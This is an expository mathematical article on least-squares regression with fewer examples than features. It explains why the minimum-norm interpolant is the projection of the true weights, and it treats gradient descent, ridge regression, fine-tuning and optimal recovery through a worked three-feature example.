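# Least-squares learning with fewer samples than input dimensions, and the minimum-norm interpolant

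## What fewer examples than features leave undetermined

Linear regression predicts a number from a list of measurements by multiplying each measurement by a weight and adding up the results. It chooses the weights using examples with known answers, usually by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors on those examples. This normally gives a single set of weights when there are many more examples than measurements, but when there are fewer, infinitely many sets fit every example exactly, and their predictions for a new case can differ by any amount.

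Statisticians have commonly taken an exact fit as a warning that a rule has memorised its examples and will predict badly. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) explain in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that interest in exact fits has grown mainly because the best neural networks appear to fit their training data exactly and still often predict well. The linear case is simple enough to work out in full.

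### The linear model

An example consists of an input x, which is a vector of d numbers called features, and a label y, which is a single number. The learner has n examples. The linear model assumes that one fixed vector of true weights, w*, produced all the labels:

yᵢ = xᵢ · w* + εᵢ, for i = 1, …, n.

The dot stands for the sum of the products of matching entries, and εᵢ is label noise, a random error with mean zero and variance σ². Stacking the inputs as the rows of a data matrix X, with n rows and d columns, turns the n equations into one: y = Xw* + ε. The learner knows X and y and wants w*. The least-squares objective scores a candidate w by

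‖y − Xw‖² = (y₁ − x₁ · w)² + … + (yₙ − xₙ · w)².

The least-squares loss is never negative. A weight vector with zero loss reproduces every training label and is called an interpolant.

A small case shows what goes wrong when n is less than d. Take two inputs with three features each, (1,0,1) and (0,1,1), true weights (3,0,0) and no noise. The labels are then 3 and 0. A learner who sees only the inputs and labels must solve

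w₁ + w₃ = 3 and w₂ + w₃ = 0,

which is two equations in three unknowns. Any value of w₃ will do, provided the other two weights follow it. Setting w₃ to 0 gives the truth. Setting it to 3 gives (0,−3,3), an exact fit that puts no weight at all on the one feature that matters. The full set of solutions is

(3,0,0) + t(1,1,−1), for any number t.

The vector (1,1,−1) has a dot product of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 with the first input and 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 with the second. Adding any multiple of it to the weights therefore leaves both predictions unchanged.

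### Counting what is left free

The same argument works in any dimension. If two weight vectors both reproduce the labels, their difference has a dot product of zero with every training input. The vectors with that property form the null space of X. Conversely, adding a null-space vector to an interpolant gives another interpolant. We can therefore get every interpolant by finding one and adding each null-space vector to it, as described in Stanford University's lecture slides *Least-norm solutions of underdetermined equations*. The interpolants form a flat set (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional version of one) parallel to the null space and usually shifted away from the origin. When the n inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, this set has dimension d − n. In the example, the dimension is 3 − 2 = 1, so the set is a line.

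Independent inputs also guarantee that an exact fit exists for any list of labels, and Hastie and colleagues note that inputs are generically independent when n is below d. If the inputs are dependent, an exact fit may not exist. For example, no weight vector can give different labels to two copies of the same input. The lecture notes *Learning without noise* state the general condition that the label vector must equal Xw for some weight vector w. Noise-free labels always meet this condition because they equal Xw*.

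A perfect score on the training data is therefore very weak evidence here. A learner with independent inputs and n below d would get the same score on randomly generated labels. Hastie and colleagues point to a similar result beyond linear models, an experiment in which state-of-the-art neural networks fitted entirely random labels.

The data span, also called the row space of X, is the set of all weighted sums of the training inputs. It has dimension n when the inputs are independent and a lower dimension otherwise. Every vector in it is at right angles to every vector in the null space. Musco explains in *Linear Least Squares, Projection, Pseudoinverses* that any weight vector is the sum of a part in the data span and a part in the null space, and that only the data-span part affects the outputs on the training inputs. Noise-free labels from independent inputs therefore determine the n-dimensional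 data-span part of w* completely and give no information about its part in the other d − n dimensions.

In the running example, the data determine two combinations of the weights, w₁ + w₃ and w₂ + w₃, but none of the individual weights, since all three change with t. So n examples do not necessarily determine n of the d weights.

The same split applies to predictions. If a new input is a weighted sum of the training inputs, every interpolant predicts the same weighted sum of the training labels. The input (1,1,2) is the sum of the two training inputs, so every exact fit predicts 3 + 0 = 3, which is correct. The input (1,0,0) lies outside the data span, so its prediction is 3 + t, which can be any number. If new inputs vary continuously in all d dimensions, almost every one has some part outside the data span.

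### Two ways to measure the error

Two measures of a learner's error are in common use. The Euclidean error is the squared distance between the estimated and true weights, ‖w − w*‖², and is useful when the goal is to estimate the weights themselves. The prediction error is the expected squared difference between the estimated and true noise-free outputs on a fresh input x, and is useful when only accurate predictions matter. Comparing predictions with noisy fresh labels instead would add the noise variance σ² to every learner's prediction error, so their ranking would stay the same.

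To see how the two are related, write δ for w − w* and assume, as Hastie and colleagues do, that every feature has mean zero. The squared difference in outputs is (x · δ)², which multiplies out into terms δⱼδₖxⱼxₖ, one for each pair of features. Averaging over fresh inputs replaces each product xⱼxₖ by its expected value. Those expected values form the covariance matrix Σ, with the variances of the features on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. So

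prediction error = δᵀΣδ.

For uncorrelated features with variances s₁, …, s_d, the prediction error is s₁δ₁² + … + s_dδ_d², so a mistake in a weight counts in proportion to the variance of its feature. If the features are isotropic (uncorrelated and of equal variance) and that variance is 1, then Σ is the identity matrix and the prediction error equals the Euclidean error, δ₁² + … + δ_d². Kur and Pathak (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, work in this setting and use the squared distance to w* as their only measure of error.

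Outside that case, the two measures can rank learners in opposite orders. Ignoring for now whether they fit any training data, we can compare the estimates (2,0,0) and (3,0,2) when the true weights are again (3,0,0). Their squared Euclidean errors are 1 and 4. If the features are uncorrelated, and the first has variance 1 and the third has variance 0.01, their prediction errors are 1 and 0.04. The second estimate is further from the true weights but predicts much better, because its error is in the weight of a feature that hardly varies.

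Correlation between features can widen the gap between Euclidean error and prediction error further. In both training inputs of the running example, the third feature equals the sum of the first two. If every future input obeys the same rule, then x · (1,1,−1) is always zero and all the interpolants predict perfectly, even though their Euclidean error, 3t², has no upper limit. The learner cannot infer from the two examples that the rule will hold, because any two independent inputs with three features satisfy some linear rule of this kind. Whether the rule holds outside the sample depends on the distribution of inputs, so the learner has to assume the rule or check it on further inputs.

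The baseline for either measure is the zero predictor, which ignores the data and always outputs zero. For isotropic features of unit variance, its error is ‖w*‖², which Hastie and colleagues call the null risk. In the running example this is 9, while an interpolant has error 3t², so an exact fit beats the zero predictor only if t lies between about −1.73 and 1.73. The weights (5,2,−2), with t = 2, reproduce both labels but have error 12, which is worse than the zero predictor's.

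### Where the case arises

Some of the most extreme cases come from genetics. In *A Flexible Method for Genomics‐Based Quantitative Genetics in Wild Study Systems*, Aspheim, Aase and colleagues (2026) studied house sparrows on islands off northern Norway, using 182,848 genetic markers (SNPs, positions where the DNA of individuals differs by one letter). They had body-mass measurements for 1,918 of the genotyped birds, so the data leave at least 180,930 dimensions of a linear rule from markers to body mass undetermined. Aspheim and colleagues say that the effect of each marker therefore cannot be estimated from the marker matrix. But one of their main aims was to predict each bird's breeding value, the sum of its marker effects, and prediction error is what matters for that aim.

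Human genomic data sets also tend to have fewer examples than features. In *A compact encoding of the genome suitable for machine learning prediction*, Fatapour and Brody (2025) describe the usual problem as having about a million relevant markers and 1,000 to 10,000 patients. Even the large *All of Us* collection of the US National Institutes of Health, in the release they used, had 1,814,517 variants for 165,127 participants, about eleven times as many variants as people. They reduced d by replacing each genome with 88 averages over stretches of chromosome, which left far more people than features.

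Few-shot learning typically has n below d because the system must learn each new task from a handful of examples. In *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers*, Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues (2018) classified images by passing them through a neural network and fitting a new linear rule to the network's many output features for each task. They used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. The penalty gives the problem a single solution, where plain least squares would have many. They also rearranged the computation to invert an n-by-n matrix instead of a d-by-d one, which takes less computation when n is small.

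A more recent case shows that predictions can improve while the weights remain undetermined. In *Meta-LSQ*, Sulc (2026) fitted curves through ten points using 200 fixed sine waves as features, then added the slope of the curve at each point. This in principle doubled the number of equations, but numerically the slopes added only about three independent directions, because nearby values of a smooth curve almost determine its slope. Neither version came close to determining the 200 coefficients, yet adding the slopes made the fitted function about five times more accurate on random test curves built from the same waves. Sulc also found that methods that choose the ridge penalty by the fit at the ten points can select the smallest penalty even when the curve is very inaccurate elsewhere.

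The same shortage arises when researchers train linear classifiers, called probes, on a language model's internal activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of labelled examples from 2 to 1,024, and the smallest training sets had far fewer examples than an activation vector has coordinates. Because the probes used logistic regression, the least-squares formulas do not apply to them, though the dimension-counting argument still does.

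Linear models can approximate neural networks through linearisation. If training moves a network's parameters only slightly from their starting values, the change in its output is approximately the dot product of the output's gradient at the start and the change in the parameters. The gradient then plays the part of x and the parameter change the part of w, so d is the number of parameters, which can far exceed the number of examples. Hastie and colleagues give this as a main reason for studying linear models with n below d. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is close to this linearised regime. It also says that the linear theory often overstates how many examples a real network needs, because ordinary networks learn new features while a linearised network keeps the ones it started with.

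### What a learner still has to decide

All interpolants fit the labels exactly, so the learner needs another rule for choosing among them. Kur and Pathak describe a common rule, which is to choose an interpolant of smallest norm. With the Euclidean norm, this gives a single vector, the minimum-norm interpolant ŵ. Which exact fit should a learner choose, and is there a good argument for the shortest? How close is the chosen fit to w*, given n examples and possibly noisy labels? What would the learner have to know or assume about the features or w* to do better?

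## The minimum-norm interpolant is the projection of the true weights

When the labels are noise-free, the minimum-norm interpolant ŵ is the point in the data span closest to the true weights w*. This is the main argument for choosing ŵ, and it doesn't assume that w* has a small norm.

### A formula for the shortest fit

Suppose first that the n inputs are linearly independent, so that an exact fit exists for any labels. We want to minimise ‖w‖² subject to Xw = y. Rosasco, in *Least squares and overpamaterization*, does this with Lagrange multipliers, a method that adds a multiple of each constraint to the objective. With one multiplier per example, collected in a vector μ, the new objective is

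‖w‖² + μᵀ(y − Xw).

Its gradient with respect to w is 2w − Xᵀμ, which is zero when w = Xᵀμ/2. The solution is therefore a weighted sum of the training inputs. Writing c for μ/2 and putting w = Xᵀc into the constraint gives XXᵀc = y, and so

ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The n × n matrix XXᵀ contains the pairwise dot products of the training inputs. It has an inverse exactly when the inputs are linearly independent. However large d is, the learner only has to solve n equations for the n entries of c.

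The running example had inputs (1,0,1) and (0,1,1), labels 3 and 0, and true weights (3,0,0). Each input has a dot product of 2 with itself and 1 with the other, so the equations are

2c₁ + c₂ = 3 and c₁ + 2c₂ = 0.

The solution is c = (2,−1), which gives ŵ = 2(1,0,1) − (0,1,1) = (2,−1,1). This ŵ fits both labels, since 2 + 1 = 3 and −1 + 1 = 0. The squared length of ŵ is 6, while that of the true weights is 9.

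For independent inputs, Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of X, written X⁺, so the formula shortens to ŵ = X⁺y. The pseudoinverse exists for every matrix. To define it in general, we use the singular value decomposition, which provides perpendicular unit vectors v₁, v₂, … in the data span and perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂, … in the space of labels. Multiplying vⱼ by X gives sⱼuⱼ, where sⱼ is a positive number, the singular value. Then

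ŵ = X⁺y = (u₁ · y / s₁)v₁ + (u₂ · y / s₂)v₂ + …

In the example, v₁ points along (1,1,2) with s₁² = 3, and v₂ points along (1,−1,0) with s₂² = 1. The two terms are (0.5,0.5,1) and (1.5,−1.5,0), which again add up to (2,−1,1). If the inputs are dependent and no exact fit exists, X⁺y is the shortest vector that minimises the least-squares loss.

### Why no other interpolant in the span exists

Suppose two interpolants both lie in the data span. Their difference then lies in the span too, and also in the null space, because the two give the same output on every training input. Since the span and the null space are at right angles, the difference is at right angles to itself, which is true only of the zero vector. The two interpolants are therefore equal. Gruber and Avron (2024), in *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias*, stress that this holds whatever algorithm produced the solution.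 To prove that a procedure returns ŵ, we only need to check that its output fits the labels and is a weighted sum of the inputs.

The proof that ŵ is the shortest interpolant takes one more line. Every interpolant has the form ŵ + z with z in the null space. Since ŵ and z are at right angles, Pythagoras gives

‖ŵ + z‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖z‖²,

which is smallest when z is zero. The true weights in the example are ŵ + (1,1,−1), and the squared lengths are 6 + 3 = 9. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses the same split for dependent inputs. There, the shortest minimiser of the least-squares loss lies in the span and is the only minimiser in it.

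Both proofs work for any labels that can be fit exactly, including noisy or random ones, so they give no reason yet to expect ŵ to be near w*.

### Noise-free labels give the projection

If the labels are noise-free, we can replace y by Xw* in the formula:

ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Xw* = Pw*, where P = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X.

P is the projection onto the data span because it maps null-space vectors to zero and leaves vectors in the span unchanged. A null-space vector z has Xz = 0, so Pz = 0. A vector in the span has the form Xᵀc, and PXᵀc = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(XXᵀ)c = Xᵀc. In the example, P maps the true weights (3,0,0) to (2,−1,1), which the learner recovers. The learner misses the residual (1,1,−1), whose squared length, 3, is the Euclidean error of ŵ.

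Of all vectors in the data span, Pw* has the smallest Euclidean error. To prove this, take any v in the span. The vector v − Pw* also lies in the span, while the residual w* − Pw* lies in the null space, so Pythagoras applies again:

‖v − w*‖² = ‖v − Pw*‖² + ‖w* − Pw*‖².

The second term is the same for every v, so the error is smallest when the first term is zero, which happens only at v = Pw*. In the example, every vector in the span has the form (a, b, a + b), and its error is (a − 3)² + b² + (a + b)². The minimum is 3, at a = 2 and b = −1. With only the first input, the smallest possible error is 4.5, at (1.5, 0, 1.5).

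The span also contains the zero vector, so the result applies to the zero predictor. Its error exceeds that of Pw* by ‖Pw*‖², which is 9 − 3 = 6 in the example. With noise-free labels, ŵ therefore has a smaller Euclidean error than the zero predictor, unless every label is zero and the two coincide. Other interpolants can have a larger error than the zero predictor, as the exact fit (5,2,−2) does.

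The comparison covers only vectors in the span of the training inputs. The true weights usually lie outside this span, and the comparison doesn't show whether a learner has any reason to choose weights there.

### Why the learner can compute a projection of unknown weights

It may seem odd that a learner can find the closest point to a vector it does not know. Finding the closest point v of the data span means making w* − v perpendicular to every training input:

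xᵢ · (w* − v) = 0, or equivalently xᵢ · v = xᵢ · w*, for i = 1, …, n.

The right-hand side, xᵢ · w*, is the noise-free label yᵢ, so a point in the span is the closest to w* exactly when it fits every label. The learner can therefore find this point from the inputs and their n labels, without knowing the d entries of w*.

This works because the subspace is the span of the inputs. By contrast, the vector of the form (a,0,0) closest to w* has a = w₁*, the first true weight, which the two labels in the example do not determine.

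The learner can compute the closest point but not its distance from w*. If the true weights had been (2,−1,1) + s(1,1,−1) for any number s, the labels and ŵ would have been the same, but the Euclidean error would have been 3s². The learner knows that ‖w*‖² is at least 6 but has no upper limit for it, so the error can be very large even though ŵ is the best vector in the span.

### Where noise and the choice of norm matter

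Noise-free labels enter the argument only where yᵢ replaces xᵢ · w*. With label noise, the same formula gives

ŵ = Pw* + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε.

For given inputs, the noise term averages to zero, so the average of ŵ over the noise is still Pw*. Hastie and colleagues use this to compute the bias of ŵ. But a single fit misses the projection. If the second label in the example were 1 instead of 0, ŵ would be (5/3,−1/3,4/3), and the Euclidean error would rise from 3 to about 3.67. The noise moves the estimate only within the span of the inputs and leaves the missing null-space part unchanged.

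The argument relies on the Euclidean norm throughout, since "shortest", "closest" and "perpendicular" all refer to it. Suppose the learner instead chose the interpolant that minimizes w₁²/4 + w₂² + w₃², which penalizes weight on the first feature less. It would choose (8/3, −1/3, 1/3), whose squared Euclidean error is 1/3. Minimizing 4w₁² + w₂² + w₃², which penalizes that weight more, would give (1, −2, 2), with squared error 12. Both interpolants fit the labels exactly, but neither lies in the data span.

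A change of units has the same effect. Recording the first feature in units half as large doubles its values and halves the weight it needs. The ordinary minimum-norm interpolant for the rescaled data then makes the same predictions as (8/3,−1/3,1/3) did on the original data. A learner who uses ŵ has therefore chosen a scale for each feature, perhaps without noticing. The learner may have good reasons for a particular scale, but those reasons do not come from the labels.

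Oravkin and Rebeschini (2021), in *On Optimal Interpolation in Linear Regression*, construct a case with noisy labels and unequal variances in which ŵ predicts arbitrarily worse than another interpolant that does not require knowing w*. Even without noise, when the variances are unequal, another predictor in the span can have lower prediction error than Pw*.

### Gradient descent from zero

Many learners never use the formula. They start from some weights and repeatedly take a small step that reduces the least-squares loss. With step size α, gradient descent makes the update

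wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + αXᵀ(y − Xwₖ).

The vector y − Xwₖ lists the current errors on the training examples, so each update adds a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the weights start at zero, they stay in the data span. If descent also converges to an exact fit, it must converge to ŵ, the only interpolant in that span, so it finds the shortest solution without any penalty on length. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, note that stochastic gradient descent, which uses only part of the data in each step, has the same tendency when it starts at zero with suitable step sizes.

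Convergence requires a small enough step size α. Along the direction vⱼ, each update multiplies the distance from ŵ by 1 − αsⱼ². That factor lies between −1 and 1 for every j if α is positive and less than 2/s₁², where s₁ is the largest singular value. Gruber and Avron give this condition, while Hastie and colleagues use a stricter one, α ≤ 1/s₁², which also prevents overshooting.

In the example s₁² is 3, so α must be below 2/3. With α = 1/3, descent from zero passes through (1,0,1), (4/3,−1/3,1) and (14/9,−5/9,1) and converges to (2,−1,1). The Euclidean error falls from 9 to 5, then to 3.89 and 3.40, approaching 3. With α = 1, the distance to (2,−1,1) along (1,1,2) would double at every step.

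### Ridge regression with a vanishing penalty

Ridge regression minimises ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖² for some λ > 0. A null-space part in w would add length without improving the fit, so the minimiser has none, and ridge regression gives a span predictor at every λ. Setting the gradient to zero gives two equivalent formulas:

w_λ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

As λ goes to zero, the second formula becomes the formula for ŵ. Relative to ŵ, the penalty shrinks the part along vⱼ by the factor sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + λ), which tends to 1. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* proves the same limit for dependent inputs. (Hastie and colleagues divide the first term of the objective by n, so a given λ in their notation means a penalty n times as strong.)

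At λ = 1, the factors in the example are 3/4 and 1/2, and the estimate is (1.125,−0.375,0.75). It predicts 1.875 and 0.375 for labels of 3 and 0, and its Euclidean error is about 4.22. At λ = 0.01 the error is about 3.0005. Every ridge estimate lies in the span, where Pw* has the smallest error, 3. Noise-free labels already give Pw* without a penalty, so a penalty can reduce the Euclidean error only when the labels contain noise.

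The second formula, which Bertinetto and colleagues used for few-shot learning, takes less computation. Rosasco estimates about nd² + d³ operations for the first formula and n²d + n³ for the second. The first therefore takes (d/n)² times as many operations, or roughly 9,000 times as many for the house-sparrow data.

### Starting somewhere else

If gradient descent starts at a nonzero vector w₀, each step still adds only a vector in the data span. The null-space part of w₀ therefore never changes, while the span part moves until the labels fit. Gruber and Avron prove that, under the same step-size condition, the limit is

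ŵ + (I − P)w₀,

which equals Pw* + (I − P)w₀ when the labels are noise-free. The limit is the interpolant nearest to w₀. To see why, write an interpolant as w₀ + u. The change u must satisfy Xu = y − Xw₀, and the shortest such u is the one in the data span, which is where descent makes all its changes. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) extends the argument to models that pass x · w through a strictly increasing function.

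Subtracting w* from the noise-free limit leaves (I − P)(w₀ − w*), so training removes all of the initial error except its null-space part. Starting the example at (1,1,−1), which lies wholly in the null space, gives (2,−1,1) + (1,1,−1) = (3,0,0), which equals w*. Starting at (−1,−1,1) gives (1,−2,2), with a squared error of 12, compared with 3 when starting from zero. Both nonzero starts have the same length and both runs fit the labels perfectly, so the training data can't be used to tell which start is better.

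Descent can also start far from the true weights and still reach them. The vector (11,1,9) is at squared distance 146 from the true weights, while zero is at squared distance 9. But (11,1,9) equals (1,1,−1) + 10(1,0,1), and the large second part lies in the span of the two examples, where descent corrects it. Descent from this start reaches the true weights (3,0,0) exactly.

A random start increases the prediction error on average. *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for isotropic Gaussian inputs, moving from ŵ by a random null-space vector adds that vector's expected squared length to the average error. The example follows the same rule if its two starts are equally likely, since the average error is then (0 + 12)/2 = 6, the original 3 plus the displacement's squared length of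 3.

### Fine-tuning on few examples

Fine-tuning a linear model starts from weights w₀ learned in earlier training. The n new examples correct w₀ in at most n directions, and the final model keeps the components of w₀ in the remaining directions, at least d − n of them. With noise-free labels, starting from w₀ therefore gives a smaller Euclidean error than starting from zero exactly when the null-space part of w₀ is closer to that of w* than zero is.

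Kim and colleagues work out when this happens if pretraining is itself a minimum-norm fit, to m examples of a related task with true weights w* + δ. Fine-tuning then selects the interpolant of the new data nearest to the pretrained weights. For isotropic Gaussian features, m below d − 1 and noise-free source labels, pretraining multiplies the average null-space error by

1 − m/d + (m/d)‖δ‖²/‖w*‖².

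If m = d/2 and ‖δ‖² = 0.1‖w*‖², the factor is 0.55, so the error falls by 45 percent. If ‖δ‖² is instead 2‖w*‖², the factor is 1.5, and starting from zero would have given a smaller error.

Noise in the source labels raises the threshold for pretraining to help. From their formulas, ‖w*‖² − ‖δ‖² must then exceed the source noise variance times d/(d − m − 1). This threshold grows without limit as m approaches d − 1, so pretraining on a related task can do harm simply because the task's sample size is close to the number of features. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) reports a similar peak in the error on the new task when the source task has about as many features as examples.

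*Rethinking How to Leverage Cheap Physics for Data-Efficient Neural Operators* (Zhang and Liang, 2026) applies this to neural operators, networks that map the inputs of a differential equation, such as its initial conditions, to its solution. Each label requires a numerical simulation, but checking whether a proposed solution satisfies the equation takes little computation. Zhang and Liang pretrained the networks on unlabelled inputs, penalising violations of the equation, and then fine-tuned them on labelled solutions. For a linearised network, they prove that fine-tuning never changes the null-space part of the initial error, so pretraining can reduce error in directions that the labels cannot correct.

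On Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, their pretrained network had a lower error with 200 labelled trajectories than a randomly initialised one had with 2,000. Using the physics to choose which inputs to label was not consistently better than choosing them at random. The result fits the linear account well, but the networks are nonlinear, so the theorem explains the gain only as far as the linearisation holds. Zhang and Liang also consider pretraining on an inaccurate equation, which can increase the model's error in the directions that the labels do not correct.

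Weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weights during training, pulls the weights towards zero and so gradually erases the null-space part of w₀. This helps after a random start, but after good pretraining it discards useful information. Muscarnera and colleagues estimate that plain gradient descent needs on the order of 1/(αλ) steps to erase the null-space part, and that a suitably tuned momentum method needs about the square root of that number. A penalty on ‖w − w₀‖² keeps the null-space part, because its solution tends to the interpolant nearest to w₀ as the penalty's strength goes to zero.

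Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, used a penalty of this second kind to test how closely fine-tuning follows the linear approximation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, by training small additions to some of its weight matrices. On a sentiment task, the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its linearised version was 2.79 without a penalty and 1.71 with the strongest one, but accuracy fell from 91.6 to 89.3 percent. Weak penalties increased the distance, to as much as 3.40. The quality of the linear approximation thus depends on how the model is trained.

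The conclusion that fine-tuning preserves the null-space part also depends on how the model represents its weights. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) studies a network that is linear in its inputs but builds each weight from a product of parameters. Gradient descent on those parameters rescales each coordinate of the update by a different amount. The weights can therefore move from w₀ in directions outside the data span, and the initialization influences which features the network learns as well as its final weights.

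## Why leaving the data span does not help without further knowledge

With noise-free labels, ŵ is the closest point in the data span to the true weights. The true weights usually lie outside the span, so a learner could get closer by leaving it in the right direction. In the running example, adding (1,1,−1) to ŵ = (2,−1,1) gives the true weights (3,0,0). Subtracting it gives (1,−2,2), which fits the same labels and has the same squared length, 9. The learner cannot tell from the labels whether to add the vector or subtract it.

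### The mirror-image target

Every true weight vector w* has a mirror image across the data span. If w* = ŵ + z, where z is the null-space part that the learner misses, the mirror image is ŵ − z. Both vectors produce the same training labels, because z changes no training output, and both have squared length ‖ŵ‖² + ‖z‖².

Now let the learner choose any weights v. Averaging the Euclidean error over the two possible targets gives

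½‖v − (ŵ + z)‖² + ½‖v − (ŵ − z)‖² = ‖v − ŵ‖² + ‖z‖²,

since the cross terms cancel. The choice v = ŵ has error ‖z‖² for both targets, and every other choice has a higher average. If v improves on ŵ by some amount for one target, it does worse than ŵ for the other by that amount plus 2‖v − ŵ‖².

For example, (2.5,−0.5,0.5) is halfway between ŵ and the true weights, (3,0,0). Moving there from ŵ lowers the error by 2.25, from 3 to 0.75, if the target is (3,0,0), but raises it by 3.75, from 3 to 6.75, if the target is (1,−2,2).

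The method that produced v makes no difference, because even a nonlinear or iterative method receives the same inputs and labels for both targets and so must return the same v. To do better than ŵ, the learner needs information that makes one target more likely than the other.

### Guarding against the worst case

Suppose the learner knows only that the true weights have length at most R. Every interpolant has the form ŵ + z, so the candidates are those with

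‖z‖² ≤ R² − ‖ŵ‖².

The candidates form a ball in the null-space directions, centred at ŵ. If R² − ‖ŵ‖² is negative, there are no candidates, and we know from the labels that the bound was wrong. Otherwise the largest possible error of ŵ is R² − ‖ŵ‖². Any other estimate v has a larger maximum error, because its average error over two opposite points on the edge of the ball is R² − ‖ŵ‖² + ‖v − ŵ‖². With R = 3 in the example, the candidates form the line segment from (1,−2,2) to (3,0,0), and ŵ is its midpoint. The learner needs R to state the guarantee but not to compute ŵ.

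This argument belongs to optimal recovery, a theory of estimation from limited measurements that assumes no probability distribution. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, trace its results on minimum-norm interpolation to Golomb and Weinberger (1959), with later work by Sard and by Micchelli and Rivlin (1977). The general method is to take every candidate that agrees with both the data and the prior knowledge, and choose the centre of the smallest ball containing them, called the Chebyshev centre. By definition, this centre minimises the largest distance to any candidate, which is the reason *Optimal reduced model algorithms for data-based state estimation* (2019) gives for choosing it.

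For most kinds of prior knowledge, the Chebyshev centre is hard to compute. *Approximation of Functions* (2026) notes that choosing any other candidate at most doubles the worst-case distance compared with the centre, and so at most quadruples the worst-case squared error. In the example, (3,0,0) reaches this limit, with a worst-case squared error of 12 compared with 3 for ŵ.

Taking the worst case over the labels as well gives a much less informative criterion. *S-Procedure Relaxation* (2023) distinguishes the local worst-case error, for the labels observed, from the global one, the largest over all possible labels. A locally optimal rule is also globally optimal, but the converse fails when n is below d. The true weights might have length R and lie in the null space. All the labels would then be zero, so no rule can guarantee an error below R². The zero predictor guarantees exactly R²,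 so it is globally optimal even though it ignores the data. The local criterion does distinguish it from the minimum-norm interpolant. Given the labels 3 and 0 and R = 3, the zero predictor's error could be as large as 9.

### Worst-case predictions

The same ball limits the error of a single prediction. For a new input x, the error of ŵ is x · z, which depends only on the part of x outside the data span. Its size is at most

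‖(I − P)x‖ × √(R² − ‖ŵ‖²).

For the input (1,0,0) in the example, the first factor is √(1/3) and the second is √3, so the error is at most 1. Since ŵ predicts 2, the true output lies between 1 and 3, and the two mirror-image targets give those two values. For an input inside the span, such as (1,1,2), the error bound is zero. Raginsky and Recht prove a more general bound for a set of new inputs and show that some candidate comes arbitrarily close to it.

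If the learner cares about average prediction error instead, each direction counts according to its variance, but ŵ still minimises the largest possible error. For two opposite candidates ŵ + z and ŵ − z, the errors of any v differ by 2z, so in any norm at least one of them is as large as z, which is the size of ŵ's error for both candidates. The square root of the prediction error behaves like a norm for any covariance matrix Σ, so the same argument applies whatever the variances of the features.

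*Fast approximation by periodic kernel-based lattice-point interpolation with application in uncertainty quantification* (Kaarnioja, Kazashi and colleagues, 2020) proves the corresponding result for functions of many variables. Each value of the unknown function is its inner product with a known element of the function space, so the function takes the place of w* and d is infinite. The paper shows that the minimum-norm interpolant has the smallest worst-case error, in any norm that the space allows, among all algorithms that use the same function values.

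The result also gives a way to bound the interpolant's error, which was hard to do directly. A bound was already known for a simpler method based on Fourier series. Since the interpolant is optimal, its worst-case error cannot exceed that of the simpler method, so the same bound applies.

Errors can be measured in any norm, but the prior bound on w* has to be Euclidean. Suppose the learner knows instead that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 5. The candidates are then (3,0,0) + t(1,1,−1) with t between −2 and 2/3, and their centre, (7/3,−2/3,2/3), lies outside the data span. The centre's worst-case error is about 5.3, compared with about 8.3 for ŵ and 12 for (3,0,0), the interpolant with the smallest sum of absolute values. *Approximation of Functions* describes a similar case for functions of limited steepness, where the minimum-norm interpolant is within the factor of two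 but is not the centre.

Small errors in the labels shorten the best estimate but keep it in the span. *Optimal Recovery from Inaccurate Data in Hilbert Spaces* (Foucart and Liao, 2021) treats the case where the vector of label errors has length at most η. If the training inputs are perpendicular and of unit length, and the learner otherwise knows only a bound on ‖w*‖, the best estimate is ŵ multiplied by 1 − η/‖y‖, or zero if η is larger than ‖y‖.

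### Averaging over possible targets

A Bayesian learner puts a prior distribution on the possible targets and minimises the average error, rather than the error on the least favourable target, however unlikely that target is. Here the true weights are independent Gaussian variables, each with mean zero and variance τ², so the prior favours no direction.

We can derive the posterior, the distribution of w* once the labels are known, without any matrix algebra. This prior looks the same in every set of perpendicular axes, so we can choose n axes in the data span and d − n in the null space (taking the inputs to be independent). The components of w* along these axes are independent. Noise-free labels determine the first n exactly and carry no information about the rest. The posterior is therefore Gaussian with

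mean ŵ and covariance τ²(I − P).

The mean does not depend on τ, so the learner can compute it without knowing how long the true weights are likely to be.

A quadratic loss has the form (v − w*)ᵀA(v − w*), where A is a matrix that makes the loss nonnegative for every v. Its posterior average is

(v − ŵ)ᵀA(v − ŵ) + τ² tr(A(I − P)),

where tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries. The learner's choice affects only the first term, which is zero at v = ŵ. With A equal to the identity, the loss is the Euclidean error and its smallest average is τ²(d − n). With A = Σ, it is the prediction error. Under this prior, a learner who knows the variances of all the features should still choose ŵ.

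*Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2020) uses the version with Gaussian label noise. The posterior mean is then the ridge estimate with penalty λ = σ²/τ², which tends to ŵ as the noise variance σ² goes to zero. With noise-free labels, the posterior mean is ŵ for any prior that depends only on the length of w*, provided that the mean exists. Two targets that fit the data and are mirror images about ŵ have the same length, so the prior gives them equal weight and the posterior is symmetric about ŵ.

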